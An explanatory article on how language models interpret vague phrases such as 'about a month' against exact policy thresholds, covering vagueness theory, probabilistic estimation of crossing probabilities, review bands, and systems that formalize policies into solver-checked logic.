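# How language models turn vague quantities into yes-or-no policy decisions

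## How a vague phrase meets an exact rule

Many policies depend on an exact number. A shop accepts returns up to 30 days after purchase, and a landlord wants the rent to stay below 40% of a tenant's income. People seldom describe their own affairs so exactly. They write that they bought something "about a month ago", that they have finished "most of" the work, or that a delay is "unlikely". These are vague expressions, which clearly apply in some cases and clearly don't in others, with no sharp line between the two. The number at which a policy's outcome changes is its threshold, and whoever applies the policy has to decide which side of it the vague expression falls on.

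Companies have begun to give part of that work to language models, programs that learn to read and write language from large amounts of text. *Amazon Connect enhances its agent assistance capabilities* (2025), from Amazon's cloud-computing company AWS, describes an AI agent that guides a customer-service employee through a product return by pulling up the order history, calculating the refund and starting the return. A year later, the payments-news outlet PYMNTS reported in *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) that AWS had expanded its customer-service agents again.

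### The return-window case

Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days of purchase, and a customer writes, "I bought these boots about a month ago and would like to send them back." To apply the rule, a model needs the number of days since purchase, d. It should grant the refund if d is 30 or less and refuse it otherwise.

The message contains no such number, and the obvious ways of supplying one give different results. Calendar months run from 28 to 31 days. Someone who treats a month as 30 days grants the refund, with the customer exactly at the limit. Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025), in *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*, converted one month to 43,800 minutes, based on an average month of 30.4 days. That convention is harmless in a study of words like "recently", but a shop that used it would refuse the refund because the customer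 was ten hours late. None of these conversions accounts for the word "about", which allows for 26 days or 35.

A customer at 31 days and a customer at 300 days get the same refusal, which doesn't show how close the first was to the 30-day limit. The model may go straight from the message to the decision without writing down a number, but a refusal still treats the purchase as more than 30 days old. Readings of 28 days and 33 days are both plausible here, and they lead to opposite outcomes. A reading that changes the outcome this way is a threshold-crossing interpretation.

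Often the vague phrase doesn't affect the decision. The sample returns policy on the books site of El Colegio de México, a Mexican university, sets a 30-day limit and requires a receipt or other proof of purchase. If the receipt shows that the customer bought the boots 22 days ago, the model can ignore "about a month", and an agent with access to the order history can find the date without asking. The phrase also makes no difference when it is far from the limit, since boots bought "about a year ago" miss the window on any reading. But if the boots were a gift, or the customer paid cash and lost the receipt, and the shop is still willing to consider the request, the decision depends on how the model interprets the phrase.

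Even when the purchase date is on record, the last day for a return depends on how the shop counts. UnderConsideration's *Refund policy*, from a small online shop, starts its 30 days at delivery. Shopify's *Setting up return and cancellation rules*, a help page for merchants who use its software, describes a window that opens when the last item of an order arrives, and a setting that extends the window to the next business day if it would end on a weekend or holiday. So a purchase made 33 days ago can fall inside a 30-day window. A merchant can fix a definite last day by choosing a setting, but no setting can determine how many days a customer meant by "about".

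### Vagueness, ambiguity and ignorance

If the customer had written "I got these about a month ago", the model would have a second problem, because "got" can mean "bought" or "received". This is ambiguity, where one word has several separate meanings. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity by how far apart the possible readings are. The precise readings of a vague word such as "tall" are close together ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"), while the two meanings of "bat", the animal and the baseball bat, are unrelated. It still counts vagueness as a form of ambiguity, because in both cases one expression has many possible readings.

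For someone handling returns, the more useful test is whether the speaker can clear up what a phrase meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of "child". A speaker can say whether they meant offspring or young person, but can't make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. Similarly, the customer can explain that "got" meant "bought", but if asked whether "about a month" meant 29 days or 31, they would probably have to say neither.

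Vagueness also differs from ignorance of a fact. The boots have a purchase date, whether or not anybody remembers it. The Stanford entry calls a case relatively borderline when a better method of inquiry could settle it, and absolutely borderline when no possible inquiry could. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had the second kind in mind in 1902 when he traced vagueness to the speaker's unsettled habits of language rather than to the interpreter's ignorance. The phrase "about a month ago" is vague, but it is evidence about a definite purchase date, so the shop's question of whether more than 30 days passed has a definite answer even if nobody can now find it.

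A borderline case is one where competent speakers neither clearly apply a vague expression nor clearly refuse it, such as a man of 180 cm for "tall" or perhaps 38 days for "about a month". Such cases give rise to the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for "heap" and usually credited to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) starts from the premise that one grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two don't; if two don't, three don't; and so on, until a million grains don't make a heap either. The conclusion is absurd, yet each step looks safe because a single grain seems too little to matter, a feature of vague words that philosophers call tolerance. The same argument works for days. If 30 days ago is about a month ago and one more day can't change that, then after enough steps 300 days ago is about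 a month ago too. A 30-day return window has no tolerance, since returning an item on day 31 instead of day 30 loses the customer the whole refund. The mathematician Émile Borel, quoted in the cognitive-science encyclopedia, thought questions about heaps "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer", but a shop has to give such an answer when a customer asks for a refund.

### Vagueness in the report and vagueness in the rule

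So far the rule has been exact and only the customer's report vague, but real return policies usually contain vague terms too. The El Colegio de México sample also requires that the item be "unused", and UnderConsideration accepts no "visible signs of wear or use". These vague descriptions of a thing or a situation are called fuzzy predicates, and they appear in the same policies as the exact 30 days.

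The two kinds of vagueness call for different remedies. More evidence helps with a vague report, and a receipt settles it. A vague rule can leave doubt even when the evidence is complete. If a video proves that the customer wore the boots once, for ten minutes, on a carpet, no further fact about the boots will settle whether they are "unused". The word also leaves open which features count (creases, smell, an opened box) and how much of each is too much. UnderConsideration narrows the question by also requiring attached tags and original packaging, which an employee can check at a glance.

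Philosophers disagree about the carpet case, and the disagreement has a practical side. Epistemicists hold that a vague word has a sharp boundary, which speakers cannot locate. If they are right, there is a correct answer about the boots, and a model's verdict is a guess at it. Supervaluationists hold that a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. On this view, boots still sealed in their box are unused, boots worn for a week on a building site are not, and there is no answer for the pair on the carpet until somebody decides on one. The epistemicist view is coherent, and Kenneweg and colleagues build their model on it, but a boundary that a shop can never find seems of little use to the shop. Because the shop wrote the rule, it can do something ordinary speakers cannot, which is to announce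 that "unused" will mean "with tags attached" and accept that this departs a little from ordinary usage.

Both kinds of vagueness can occur in one exchange. If a customer writes "I've hardly worn them" and the rule on wear is also vague, the model is uncertain about how much the customer has worn the items and how much wear the rule allows.

### Membership curves and probability distributions

Computing with a vague meaning requires turning it into numbers. The crudest way is to use a fixed interval. *On modeling vagueness and uncertainty in data-to-text systems through fuzzy sets* (Ramos-Soto and Pereira-Fariña, 2017) describes this as the traditional practice in programs that write text from data. For example, "tall" might cover 175 to 300 cm, so a man of 174 cm is not tall. Two representations with less abrupt boundaries are also common, and people easily confuse them.

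A membership curve shows the degree, from 0 to 1, to which each value fits a word. Zadeh (1978), in *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility*, drew one for "young". Ages up to 20 fit completely, 30 fits to degree 0.5, and ages from 40 on fit to degree 0. Between 20 and 30, the degree at age u is 1 − 2((u − 20)/20)², which gives 0.68 at age 28. Researchers can also measure such curves by asking people. In the survey behind Kenneweg and colleagues' model, English speakers read sentences such as "Tom's Birthday was 1 day ago" and rated how well "Tom had his birthday recently" applied. The survey covered six events, four time phrases and seven elapsed times, with 100 raters for each combination, for a total of 16,800 ratings. The researchers then fitted a curve for each phrase, with a peak of 1 for a perfect fit.

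A probability distribution divides a total of 1 among the values the speaker may have had in mind. *Explaining vague language* (Égré and Spector, 2024) shows how a listener could arrive at one. "Between 10 and 30 people came" fixes an interval, but "around 20 people came" means that the number lies between 20 − t and 20 + t, where the speaker has left t open. The listener has to infer the number and t together. In the paper's worked example, the scale runs from 0 to 80 in steps of ten. On hearing "around 40", the listener gives 40 a probability of 0.20 and each neighbour 0.16, falling to 0.04 at either end. These nine probabilities add up to 1, whereas the degrees on a membership curve usually don't.

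Zadeh illustrates the difference with the number of eggs a man called Hans eats for breakfast. The possibility of a given number is how easily Hans could eat that many, and it behaves like a membership degree.

| Eggs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

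Suppose a rule applies to three or more eggs. Under Zadeh's definition, the possibility of a range is the highest possibility within it, so "three or more" and "two or fewer" both get 1. These values don't help anyone decide whether the rule applies. The probabilities are 0.1 for "three or more" and 0.9 for "two or fewer", so anyone who read the possibility of "three or more" as a probability would treat a one-in-ten chance as a certainty.

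There is a route from one representation to the other, but it needs an extra ingredient. Cattaneo, in *The Likelihood Interpretation as the Foundation of Fuzzy Set Theory*, reads the height of a membership curve as proportional to the chance of hearing the word given the value. What the shop wants is the reverse, the chance of the value given the word, and by Bayes' rule

P(value | word) ∝ membership(value) × P(value),

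where P(value) is how common the value was before anyone spoke. "Tall" fits a man of 210 cm better than a man of 188 cm, but a man whom somebody calls tall is far more likely to be 188 cm, because there are so few of 210. For the boots, P(value) describes how old purchases usually are when customers ask to return them, and any calculation for "about a month" depends on it.

Some membership curves are themselves built from probabilities. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science derives a smooth curve for "tall" by supposing that the cutoff for the word varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 185 cm then counts as tall with probability 0.84. Here the height is known and the cutoff is uncertain, as when an employee has the boots in hand but is unsure what counts as "unused". With "about a month", the cutoff is known and the value is uncertain. If a model outputs only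 "0.7", a reader can't tell which kind of uncertainty the number reflects, or whether it is a probability at all. Ramos-Soto and Pereira-Fariña list similarity to a typical example, strength of preference and degree of belief as three established meanings of a membership degree.

### Three views of what the model should do

One view is that the model should treat the phrase as evidence and estimate the crossing probability, which is the probability, given what the customer said, that the true value lies beyond the threshold. This uses all the available information, and it suits "about a month" better than "unused", where there may be no true value to estimate. Another view is that the shop should fix the meaning beforehand, for example by announcing that "a month" counts as 30 days. Customers who use the same words then get the same answer and can know it in advance, but the rule creates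 sharp cutoffs like the one at 174 cm. Others would have the model decide only the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to a person. This adds wages and time, and it works only if the model can recognise doubt.

Much of the dispute is about facts. Estimation works only as well as the model's reading of a phrase matches what people mean by it. If customers who write "about a month ago" mostly mean five weeks and the model assumes four, its probabilities will be wrong however carefully it calculates. A fixed meaning gives consistent decisions even without that match, but a definition far from ordinary usage will be unfair to customers who described their purchase honestly. A three-day error can reverse the decision about the boots but not about a purchase made last week, so a model that is accurate on average may still do badly near the threshold. For referral, the open questions are whether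 a model is less confident in the cases that are in fact doubtful, and whether it can identify messages whose plausible meanings fall on both sides of the threshold without sending too many to the staff.

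## Estimating the chance that the threshold is crossed

A customer who writes "about a month ago" gives no exact date, but the phrase makes a purchase 31 days ago much more likely than one 60 days ago. A model that converts the phrase to 30 days discards this information. It grants the refund just as it would for a customer who wrote "about three weeks ago", although the first customer is far more likely to be late. To weigh a mistaken refund against a mistaken refusal without knowing the date, the shop needs an estimate of the crossing probability, here the chance that the purchase is more than 30 days old.

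### How a listener interprets "around"

Égré, Spector and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, give the general rule behind the probabilities for "around 40". They take "x is around n" to mean |x − n| ≤ y, where y is the margin that the speaker leaves open. The listener has a prior for x and another for y, meaning a set of probabilities held before hearing the phrase. One prior covers how common the different values of x are, and the other covers how wide a margin people tend to intend. The account treats the two as independent. If x is some particular number k, the statement is true only when the margin y is at least |n − k|. Bayes' rule then gives

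P(x = k | "x is around n") ∝ P(x = k) × P(y ≥ |n − k|).

The second factor serves as a membership curve that doesn't have to be drawn by hand. The weight it gives a value drops with distance from n, because a value next to n falls inside almost every margin the speaker might have meant and a distant value falls inside only the widest.

The prior on x can still outweigh the phrase, as the rarity of men of 210 cm did for "tall". Égré and colleagues prove that, for any prior, the phrase shifts the odds between two values towards the one nearer the stated number, as long as some possible margins include the nearer value but not the farther one. The shop and the customer may disagree about how old returned boots usually are, but for both of them, hearing "about a month" should shift the odds towards ages nearer a month.

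### Why a speaker would choose "around" over "between"

Égré and colleagues argue that an uncertain speaker can sometimes give more information by saying "around" than by giving a range with "between". In their example, x is a whole number from 0 to 8, and the speaker has ruled out 0 and 8. She gives 4 a probability of 0.64, 3 and 5 a probability of 0.16 each, and 1, 2, 6 and 7 a probability of 0.01 each. She wants the listener to end up with probabilities as close to hers as possible.

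The paper measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P_speaker(k) × log(P_speaker(k) / P_listener(k)),

which is how much more surprised the listener would be than the speaker, on average, when the true value came out. It is zero if the two agree completely. "Between 1 and 7" covers exactly the values the speaker considers possible, but a listener who started with no preference spreads the probability evenly over all seven, and the divergence is 0.89. "Around 4" wastes a little probability on 0 and 8. But it gives the central values more weight, as the speaker does, and the divergence falls to 0.65.

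The obvious alternative to "around 4" is "between 3 and 5", which covers 96% of the speaker's probability. It does worse because the listener would then give zero probability to values such as 2 that the speaker has not ruled out, and Égré and Spector explain that a single such zero makes the divergence infinite. The result depends heavily on that penalty, and real listeners allow for some error. If a listener reserved 5% for the possibility that the speaker was slightly off, and spread it over the six other values, "between 3 and 5" would have a divergence of about 0.24, well below that of "around 4". The example shows that "around" can convey which values the speaker thinks likelier, which a plain range cannot, but it doesn't establish that vague words are generally better than ranges.

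So the speaker's choice of words also gives the listener evidence. In a simulation by Égré and colleagues, a speaker whose beliefs peak at 4 but stretch from 1 to 7 chooses "around 4" 66% of the time. A speaker who thinks all the values from 1 to 7 are equally likely chooses it only 15% of the time and mostly says "between 1 and 7". These are model predictions, not observations of people, but they fit ordinary experience. A customer with no idea when in the last two months they bought the boots would probably not write "about a month ago".

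### Three customers and a 30-day limit

In this invented example with invented figures, three customers without receipts ask to return boots. They write that they bought them "about three weeks ago", "about a month ago" and "about five weeks ago", which the model converts to around 21, 30 and 35 days. Before processing the messages, the model assigns equal probability to every purchase age and to every margin from 0 to 10 days.

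The weight of day k is the number of the eleven possible margins that are wide enough to reach it, which is 11 − |n − k|. For "about a month", day 30 has a weight of 11, days 29 and 31 each have 10, and so on down to 1 for days 20 and 40. The weights sum to 121, so each day's probability is its weight divided by 121.

The days past the limit run from 31 to 40, and their weights (10 + 9 + … + 1) add up to 55. The crossing probability for "about a month" is therefore 55/121, or 0.45. It is slightly under a half because day 30, the most likely day, counts as on time. For "about three weeks", only day 31 is both possible and late, with a weight of 1, so the crossing probability is 1/121, or less than 0.01. For "about five weeks", the days from 25 to 30 are on time and their weights add up to 21, so the crossing probability is 100/121, or 0.83.

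The same calculation can take in further evidence. Suppose the shop's stock records show that this style of boot first went on sale 33 days ago. Days 34 to 40 are then impossible, and removing their weights leaves a total of 93, of which 27 belong to late days. The crossing probability for "about a month" drops from 0.45 to 0.29. A model that had reduced the phrase to "30 days" could not use the stock records, since 30 was already consistent with them.

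### From a probability to a decision

A crossing probability of 0.45 doesn't tell the shop what to do, because the two possible mistakes may differ in cost. Suppose that refunding a late return costs the shop 40, mostly in boots it can't resell at full price. Refusing a customer who was on time costs 100, because the customer complains and shops elsewhere. Having an employee look into the case costs 5, and for now assume that the employee always finds the right answer. With a crossing probability of p, the expected costs are:

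- 40p for granting the refund
- 100(1 − p) for refusing it
- 5 for a review

Review has a lower expected loss than granting when 40p is more than 5, so when p is above 0.125. It has a lower expected loss than refusing when 100(1 − p) is more than 5, so when p is below 0.95. The review band is the range of crossing probabilities between these two values, where sending the case to a person has a lower expected loss than deciding it automatically.

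| Phrase | Crossing probability | Cost of granting | Cost of refusing | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "about three weeks" | 0.01 | 0.33 | 99.17 | Grant |
| "about a month" | 0.45 | 18.18 | 54.55 | Review (5) |
| "about five weeks" | 0.83 | 33.06 | 17.36 | Review (5) |

The band is wide because a review costs much less than either mistake. It is also lopsided because wrongly refusing a refund costs more than wrongly granting one. The model must be at least 87.5% sure that the customer is on time to grant a refund on its own, and at least 95% sure that the customer is late to refuse one.

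If no employee is available, the model should grant refunds up to a crossing probability of 100/140, or about 0.71. It would then pay some customers who are probably late, but with these costs, refusing everyone above 0.5 would lose more money.

The lower edge of the band is the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of a wrong grant, and the upper edge is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of a wrong refusal. If a review cost 20 instead of 5, the band would shrink to between 0.5 and 0.8, and the model would decide all three cases itself. The band disappears if a review costs more than about 28.6. Reviews also fail sometimes, because the customer may have no record of the purchase. If an employee could establish the date only half the time and otherwise had to choose the guess with the lower expected cost, the original band would narrow to between 0.25 and 0.90.

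A shop can estimate these costs from its own accounts and debate them openly, which is an advantage of the approach. The model's probabilities are harder to defend, and a shop that relies on them needs some assurance that they match how often customers are actually late.

### How wide is "about"?

The margin of up to 10 days was an assumption, and some of the answers depend heavily on it. Changing the largest possible margin to 5 or 20 days, with everything else as before, gives these crossing probabilities:

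| Largest margin | "about three weeks" | "about a month" | "about five weeks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0 | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| 10 days | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 20 days | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The probability for "about a month" barely changes with the margin, because the limit falls at the centre of the phrase's range and a little under half the probability always lies beyond it. The other two phrases are centred away from the limit, so the margin determines how much of their probability falls on the other side. With a margin of 5 days, the model grants the first request, refuses the third and sends only "about a month" to an employee. With a margin of 20 days, it sends all three. The shop's staffing therefore depends on the margin, which customers never state.

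In their illustration, Égré and colleagues let the margin run up to n, so "around 20" could mean anything from 0 to 40, though they mention experiments in which people gave much narrower ranges. They also suggest that the margin may depend on the scale the speaker is using. In their example of rounding, a teacher who knows that 19 children came to class says "around 20" but would hardly say "around 18", because 18 isn't a round number when counting children. Customers round too, and someone who knows they bought the boots 33 days ago can honestly write "about a month". Someone who writes "about five weeks" has picked a finer unit and probably means a narrower margin. If so, the 5-day row is the better guide for "about five weeks" and the 10-day or 20-day row for "about a month", and the model can refuse the five-week customer without a review.

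The account also covers listeners who ask why the speaker chose these words, and speakers who anticipate this. In the simulation, this extra reasoning changes the listener's probabilities only slightly. After "around 4", a listener who takes the words at face value gives 4 a probability of 0.25, and one who goes through four rounds of reasoning gives it 0.27. For a shop, measuring how wide a margin customers mean would probably help more than modelling several rounds of this reasoning.

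### Language models that write the numerical conditions

Égré and colleagues define "around" themselves, but a shop would need a system that can handle any phrase a customer uses. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt at this, using Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, to translate English sentences into statements in a probabilistic programming language. A program in such a language can describe a situation that involves random choices, simulate it many times, and keep only the runs that agree with what a speaker has said.

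One of their programs describes a tug-of-war tournament in which players' strengths average 50 with a standard deviation of 20. Given this program and a few sample translations, Codex translated "pretty strong" as a strength above 60, a level that about three players in ten would exceed. It translated "several of the faculty" as three or more and, in a program about objects on a table, "only a few" as three or fewer. The prompt contained no examples of such quantifiers (words for how many or what share). Wong and colleagues call the cutoff for one such phrase arbitrary, though they found Codex's choices reasonable. They presented their design through worked examples and did not measure how closely the cutoffs matched people's.

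Each translation is a sharp condition, so using only one has the same problem as the fixed interval. But when the researchers made Codex's output more varied, Codex translated "most" variously as more than half, more than 80%, and other large fractions. A set of samples like this can serve as the open margin y.

A program that samples several translations of a vague statement, answers the question under each and averages the answers can overstate the chance that a threshold has been crossed. Suppose a contract pays out once 75% of the work is done, and a contractor reports having finished "most of it". Assume that any share from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, and that "more than half" and "more than 80%" are equally common meanings of "most". The chance that the work has passed 75% is 0.5 under the looser meaning and 1 under the stricter one, which average to 0.75. Bayes' rule gives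 0.64, because the looser meaning is true of far more contractors, so a contractor who says "most" is more likely to mean "more than half".

### Where the prior comes from

The flat prior in the boots example is almost certainly wrong. Customers who know the policy tend to act before the deadline, so 35-day-old purchases may be much rarer among return requests than 25-day-old ones. Égré and colleagues concede a related weakness in their own account, calling its assumption that speaker and listener start from the same prior "obviously disputable". The shop's calculation can work even if the customer has a different prior, as long as the shop's own is roughly right.

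A contestable prior is a more serious objection to a system that must always decide than to one that can refer cases to a person. If each day past the limit is half as common as each day within it, the crossing probability falls from 0.45 to 0.29 for "about a month" and from 0.83 to 0.70 for "about five weeks". Both stay inside the review band, so the shop still refers both cases. "About a month" would leave the band only if late days were less than about a sixth as common as days on time, or more than 22 times as common. Without reviewers, the change would turn a refusal into a grant for "about five weeks", because the shop switches from granting to refusing at 0.71.

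The best source for the prior is the shop's record of returns with known purchase dates. This record is still imperfect because people lose receipts over time, so customers without a receipt probably bought their boots longer ago than customers with one.

Where no records exist, a language model could propose the prior. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) had the language model Llama-3.1-70B write the whole program, including which background facts were relevant and how likely each value was. They tested this on short stories about sports, such as a canoe race where the reader has to infer each athlete's strength. In three experiments, the programs' answers were closer to people's than the language model's own answers were, whether it answered directly or reasoned in words first. By one measure, they were about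 as close to people's answers as two halves of the human group were to each other. This is encouraging for questions that general knowledge can settle. But people's guesses about how old returned boots are might be wrong for a particular shop, and a prior based on those guesses would be wrong in the same way.

*Large Language Bayes* (2025) describes a way to avoid relying on one contestable program. A language model writes many formal models from the same informal description, and the system draws conclusions from each and combines them in a weighted average. This helps when the models disagree, but if none of them accounts for customers hurrying to meet deadlines, the average won't either.

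### Customers with something to gain

Égré and colleagues assume a cooperative speaker who wants the listener to form accurate beliefs. But a customer whose boots are 36 days old wants a refund, and may say "about a month", which is defensible, rather than "28 days", which would be a lie.

In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) tested whether people exploit this difference. Senders learned the chance of drawing a red ball from a box, then chose whether to describe it to a receiver with a number or with a phrase such as "it is probable". When the sender's pay depended on the receiver's accuracy, only 14% preferred words. When the sender earned more by pushing the receiver's estimate up or down, that share rose by 25 percentage points. In a parallel experiment, where academic researchers described study results to policymakers, it rose by 29 points. Ranges such as "between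 55 and 65 percent" also became more popular, by 30 points, which suggests that senders were drawn to imprecision rather than to words themselves. Senders who preferred words also slanted their messages more when using words than when using numbers. Receivers corrected too little for this, even when they knew how the sender was paid.

A Bayesian listener can allow for such motives by adjusting how likely each customer is to use the phrase. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) extends probabilistic models of communication to listeners who consider that a speaker may have a "hidden agenda". If customers past the limit are twice as likely to write "about a month" as they would be with nothing at stake, the crossing probability for the boots rises from 0.45 to 0.63, and the case still goes to an employee. If there were no employee, late customers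 would have to be three times as likely to use the phrase before refusing and granting had equal expected losses.

Automatic grants are more open to abuse. If customers learn that "about three weeks" brings an immediate refund, some will write it whatever the actual date, and the shop can't detect this from the phrase alone. It could check a random sample of these refunds against card payments.

The model could also ask for a date or a number of days before estimating anything. In the red-ball experiment, even senders who were paid to mislead gave a number that was either within three percentage points of the truth or wrong in a direction that hurt their own interest 76% of the time. Some customers will lie, and others won't remember, but if a customer answers "34 days", one extra message has settled the question.

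## Fixing the meaning before the case arrives

A shop that doesn't want to estimate anything can decide beforehand that "a month" means 30 days, "a week" means 7, and "about" changes nothing. The customers who wrote that they bought boots "about three weeks" and "about a month" ago then get refunds, and the one who wrote "about five weeks" doesn't. An estimating model without reviewers would make the same three decisions with the invented costs and 10-day margin used earlier, but the shop doesn't need a prior, a margin or a cost for each mistake.

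The definition lets the shop treat customers who write the same words alike, and the shop can cite it when one of them complains. If the definition turns out to be bad, the shop can change a single line and look up the past decisions that depended on it. The language model also has less to get wrong, because it only fills in the number 30, and ordinary code compares that number with the limit.

Courts also fix the meaning of vague quantities in advance. Chinese criminal law refers to drugs "in relatively large quantity", which the Supreme People's Court has defined as more than 20 and less than 100 grams for drugs such as MDMA. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) turns this definition into a condition a program can check. In the paper's example, the defendant sold 10 grams, which is below the range, so no one has to interpret "relatively large" to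 classify the amount.

### From a policy document to a decision

Amazon sells a tool that checks whether a chatbot's answers follow from a company's rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains the design with a rule on parental leave:

1. The company lists the variables that the rule depends on, here isFullTime, tenureMonths and eligibleForParentalLeave.
2. It describes each variable in words, with its unit and any conversions.
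3. It writes the rule as a formula: if isFullTime is true and tenureMonths > 12, then eligibleForParentalLeave is true.
4. An employee writes that they work full-time and have been there for 18 months, and language models extract isFullTime = true and tenureMonths = 18.
5. A solver, which is a program that checks logical formulas, confirms that the answer "Yes, you are eligible" follows from the rule.

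Researchers call the first three steps formalization. A language model can draft them from a staff handbook or a returns policy if the document is clear enough. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* lists a limit of "within 30 days of purchase" as a good source for extraction and refunds on a "case-by-case basis" as a poor one.

AWS calls the descriptions in step 2 "the single most important factor in translation accuracy". Its documentation contrasts a loose description of tenureMonths with a detailed one, and they lead to different readings of what employees write:

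| | Loose description | Detailed description |
|---|---|---|
| Content | "How long the employee has worked" | Complete months of continuous employment, with years converted to months and 0 for new hires |
| "2 years" | 24, 2 or no value | 24 |
| "12 months and 20 days" | Unclear | 12 |
| "about a year" | Unclear | Probably 12, but "about" has no instruction |

AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* warns that without a stated unit, the translation may set tenureMonths to 2 for an employee who has worked for two years. The employee would then seem to be ten months short of the 12-month minimum.

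The detailed description removes that risk but doesn't specify which number to record for "about a year". The obvious value is 12, which is not more than 12, so the rule doesn't establish that the employee is eligible. But somebody who has worked there for 13 months could also say "about a year". The company could tell the chatbot to record 12 whenever an employee uses the phrase. That would be consistent, but it would fail employees who say it after working there for 13 or 14 months. The company could also tell the chatbot to ask for a start date.

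Even the exact part of the rule contains a choice that is easy to miss. An employee with 12 months and 20 days of service has worked for more than 12 months, but fails the "more than 12" test because only complete months count. AWS's examples also differ on whether exactly 12 months is enough. One sample policy grants leave after "at least 12 months", and a comment above one version of the formula reads "12+ months", but the formula requires more than 12. An employee on their first anniversary therefore qualifies under the wording but not under the formula.

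### How much consistency a company gains

In *PolicyGuard*, Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) measured consistency on confidentiality agreements. Their system turns a company's guidelines into logical rules and true-or-false questions. A language model answers the questions from the text of a contract, and a solver applies the rules. They tested it on 95 guidelines and five real contracts, a total of 475 decisions that the company's legal team had checked.

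With GPT-4.1 answering the questions, the system was right 93.4% of the time. The best of four prompts that asked the same model directly for a verdict was right 75.8% of the time. Approving everything would have scored higher, at 86.5%, because the prompted model raised so many false alarms.

Across ten runs, 97% of PolicyGuard's decisions were the same every time, and 92.1% were correct every time. With the direct prompt, 69.1% were correct every time. Putting a more precise version of the guidelines into the prompt raised single-run accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%, but only 79.3% of decisions were correct in all ten runs. So precise wording helped by itself, and having a solver make the final decision instead of the model helped further.

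PolicyGuard's advantage in accuracy may shrink as models improve. On a smaller set of 40 guidelines and four contracts, it scored 87.1% with Sonnet 4.5, while Anthropic's assistant Claude Cowork scored 85.0% reading the raw guidelines with the newer Opus 4.6. Rules that a lawyer can read and correct one at a time would still be useful if that gap closed.

### A model that selects prices but doesn't calculate them

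*Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prices group bookings for a city-owned tourism company. The company has more than 1,000 active pricing policies, and 97% of its orders in the second half of 2025 arrived as screenshots of chat messages.

When a manager uploads a policy, a language model turns it into a tree of conditions, such as the season and the size of the group. Each path through the tree ends in exactly one price. Code checks the tree for missing fields, implausible prices and contradictions, and staff can correct it before publishing.

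When an order comes in, a model extracts the travel dates, the group size and the items. Ordinary code discards any policy that doesn't cover those dates or that type of customer. The model then selects the path whose conditions fit the order and marks the words that support its choice. Code takes the price at the end of the path and multiplies it by the quantity.

In 2,598 priced items, the researchers found no fatal numeric errors, meaning invalid units, totals that don't add up or prices not found in any approved policy. The design nearly guarantees this, since code does the sums and every price comes from an approved tree. Customers could still get a wrong price even when the code multiplied correctly. For 384 items (14.8%), the unit price didn't match the company's records. Some discounts depended on proof that the order didn't mention, such as a military ID, and in other cases the software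 had misread the screenshot.

The test also provides little evidence about vague orders. Its 2,598 items come from 1,349 of the 3,842 screenshot orders. Zhang and colleagues first excluded orders in which staff had changed the items, the bundle or the policy, including the 48% where staff had edited the list of items. They then dropped orders whose travel dates or group size didn't match the final record. If a customer wrote "about 20 people" and the model recorded the wrong number, the order probably wasn't in the test.

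### Policy-as-logic and six kinds of rewording

In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) tested whether the separation also protects decisions from changes in how people phrase a question. Claude Opus 4.7 translated each policy once into a logic program and a list of the facts the program needs. For each question, a smaller model filled in the list without seeing the policy, and a solver worked out the answer. In the alternative, policy-as-prompt, the smaller model read the whole policy and answered directly.

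The researchers then had a language model rewrite every question in six ways: longer, paraphrased, with distracting details, with misleading context, in a cheerful tone, and in a frustrated tone. Another model checked that the meaning had stayed the same. The table gives the range of accuracy across four models, the largest with 120 billion parameters.

| Task | Prompt | Prompt, reworded | Logic | Logic, reworded |
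|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 1–38% | 0–27% | 61–100% | 62–98% |
| Income tax | 0–10% | 0% | 31% | 24–29% |
| Basketball salary rules | 12–39% | 13–39% | 36–50% | 37–48% |
| Workplace conduct | 95–96% | 93–95% | 93–97% | 90–94% |

Nair and colleagues also compared their method with policy-as-code, in which a model turns the policy and the question into an executable program. Policy-as-code reached at most 44% on the airline tasks, but the comparison is rough because the figures come from other papers that used other models. One of those papers, *DeonticBench* (2026), collects 6,232 tasks on taxes, baggage, immigration and housing law. Extra reasoning effort did not consistently help models on those tasks either.

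The gains came from tasks with exact criteria. Using a logic solver made no clear difference on the workplace rules, which forbid things such as working under the influence of alcohol. Once a model has judged whether a message describes such conduct, there is almost nothing left for the solver to compute.

The tax results show a danger of fixing meanings in advance. All four models scored 31% overall and had identical scores at each of three difficulty levels. They shared one logic program, so most of the errors probably came from that program. A mistake in a fixed rule gives everyone in the same position the same wrong answer, so a consistency test won't reveal it.

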